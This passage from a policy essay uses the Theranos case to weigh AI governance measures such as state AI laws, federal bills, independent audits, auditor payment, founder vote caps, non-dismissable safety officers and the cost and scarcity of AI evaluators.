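*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, though late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, said that existing law protects California employees from being fired for reporting concerns to the government or their own company, but not to the press or a private group. Those protections would have covered the complaints that Cheung and Shultz made to Balwani and Holmes, but not talking to John Carreyrou. Cheung had already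 left Theranos when she wrote to CMS, so she had to fear a lawsuit rather than being fired.

New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. Theranos had no revenue when it launched, so an equivalent law would have exempted it. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about 0.02% of the peak value of Holmes's stake.

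Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor visiting Theranos a year after the launch could have seen the failed quality checks and the proficiency tests run on other companies' machines, about 16 months before CMS sent its findings. But much would have depended on the audit's standard. Nearly all the Edison tests passed Theranos's own rule, so an auditor who checked only whether the company had followed its own policy could have given it a good report.

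The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. Axios reported later that month that the commission was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission has not announced findings against either company. It can compel a company to produce internal documents, so at Theranos it could have compared the advertised accuracy with the quality-control charts. But such an investigation usually starts after customers have relied on the claims, and only if someone has a reason to doubt the claims.

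The SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as one of three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of them law. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. An evaluator inside Theranos on August 31, 2013, could have read the email saying that no test was ready for patients. Adam Rosendorff knew that too, and his knowledge did not stop the launch. Unlike him, a federal official could not have been replaced with Balwani's dermatologist, but the official would still have needed the power to stop the launch. A rival bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A similar rule for blood tests would at least have delayed the Edison.

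### Who pays the auditor

Some outside audits may come sooner. Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. A company that hires its own auditor can presumably hire a different one next time.

Anthropic proposed a partial answer in a draft bill it circulated in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This would stop a company from buying a favorable report, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract would still have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could deal with that by collecting the fees and assigning the evaluators itself.

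Under the same draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. He thought Anthropic's business interests had won out. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating openly since June. Whatever its motive, Anthropic would be helping to set the legal threshold for blocking its own models.

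### Remedies aimed at ownership

Lawmakers or investors could limit a founder's votes. Theranos would have needed a strict cap, because in 2013 Holmes would have had a majority even with one vote per share. If no shareholder could cast more than 20% of the votes, the others could have elected a board free to dismiss her. But that would have helped only if the directors had asked whether the Edison worked. A cap would matter more at Meta or Anthropic than at OpenAI, where no single executive controls the vote.

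Companies could also stop tying pay to releases, which is practical for the people who run safety tests. If a tester owns $2 million in stock and a launch would raise the price by 5%, approving it is worth $100,000 to the tester. The company could replace the stock with cash of equal value, paid on fixed dates. For an Anthropic founder with $20 billion in stock, a 5% rise is worth $1 billion, and no salary or bonus could offset that. Making founders hold their shares for longer might discourage them from selling soon after a launch, but Holmes never sold any of hers.

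A safety officer whom the founder can't dismiss would more directly address what went wrong at Theranos, where Rosendorff had legal responsibility but not enough authority to fulfill it. The officer would also need the raw test results and the authority to delay a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could appoint such an officer, as could the OpenAI Foundation, although the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price.

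An officer who can't be dismissed can still resign in frustration, as Mark Pandori did in May 2014 and Rosendorff did that November. When an auditor resigns from an American public company, the company has to disclose the resignation and certain disagreements with the auditor. If departing laboratory directors had been required to tell CMS why they were leaving, the agency could have heard from Pandori 16 months before Cheung wrote to it.

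Such an officer might also be too cautious and block a useful model for months, since people tend to blame a safety officer for accidents and not for delays. The board could have the power to overrule the officer if it sent a regulator its reasons in writing. Holmes might still have launched under that rule, but only after creating a record of the objection.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

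Hiring twenty evaluators to do all this checking, at $500,000 a year each, would cost $10 million, less than 0.01% of the $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its share sales. AI companies can object more strongly to the delay, because a rival may release first. At Theranos, a six-week delay at the highest rate of spending would have used up $12 million, when the company had about $15 million left that November. A rich company can wait more easily than Theranos could, and a rule that applies to every developer would reduce the advantage of going first.

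A more serious objection is that evaluators who can see everything could leak a company's methods, or help someone steal a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands. According to a Bloomberg report that Nolan cited, at least some of the information in the OpenAI firings concerned the design of the company's infrastructure, which it has good reason to protect. But METR's agreement with Anthropic shows that a company can let outsiders see confidential material under agreed terms. And some checks, such as measuring how often a model obeys dangerous requests, don't require evaluators to know how the company trained the model, much as Walgreens could have tested an Edison without seeing inside it.

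Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of those people work for the companies that make the models. Schons, in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, points out that drug developers and other industries have spent most of a century working out how to test their products. AI evaluation is much younger, and its methods are less developed. Irregular, a contractor that runs security tests, mistakenly left internet access open in the exercises behind three of Anthropic's incidents and in another company's tests. When developers rely on a few specialist firms, one firm's mistake can affect several developers. Irregular said it had fixed the problem and was writing new standards.

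More training and public money for evaluators would help, but slowly. In the meantime, an auditor can do a lot without being able to build a model. The CMS inspectors did not need to know how to develop a blood test to see that Theranos had reported results after failed quality checks. An auditor could similarly check whether an AI company changed a threshold after seeing the score, how many test runs it left out of its report, and whether it released the version it tested.
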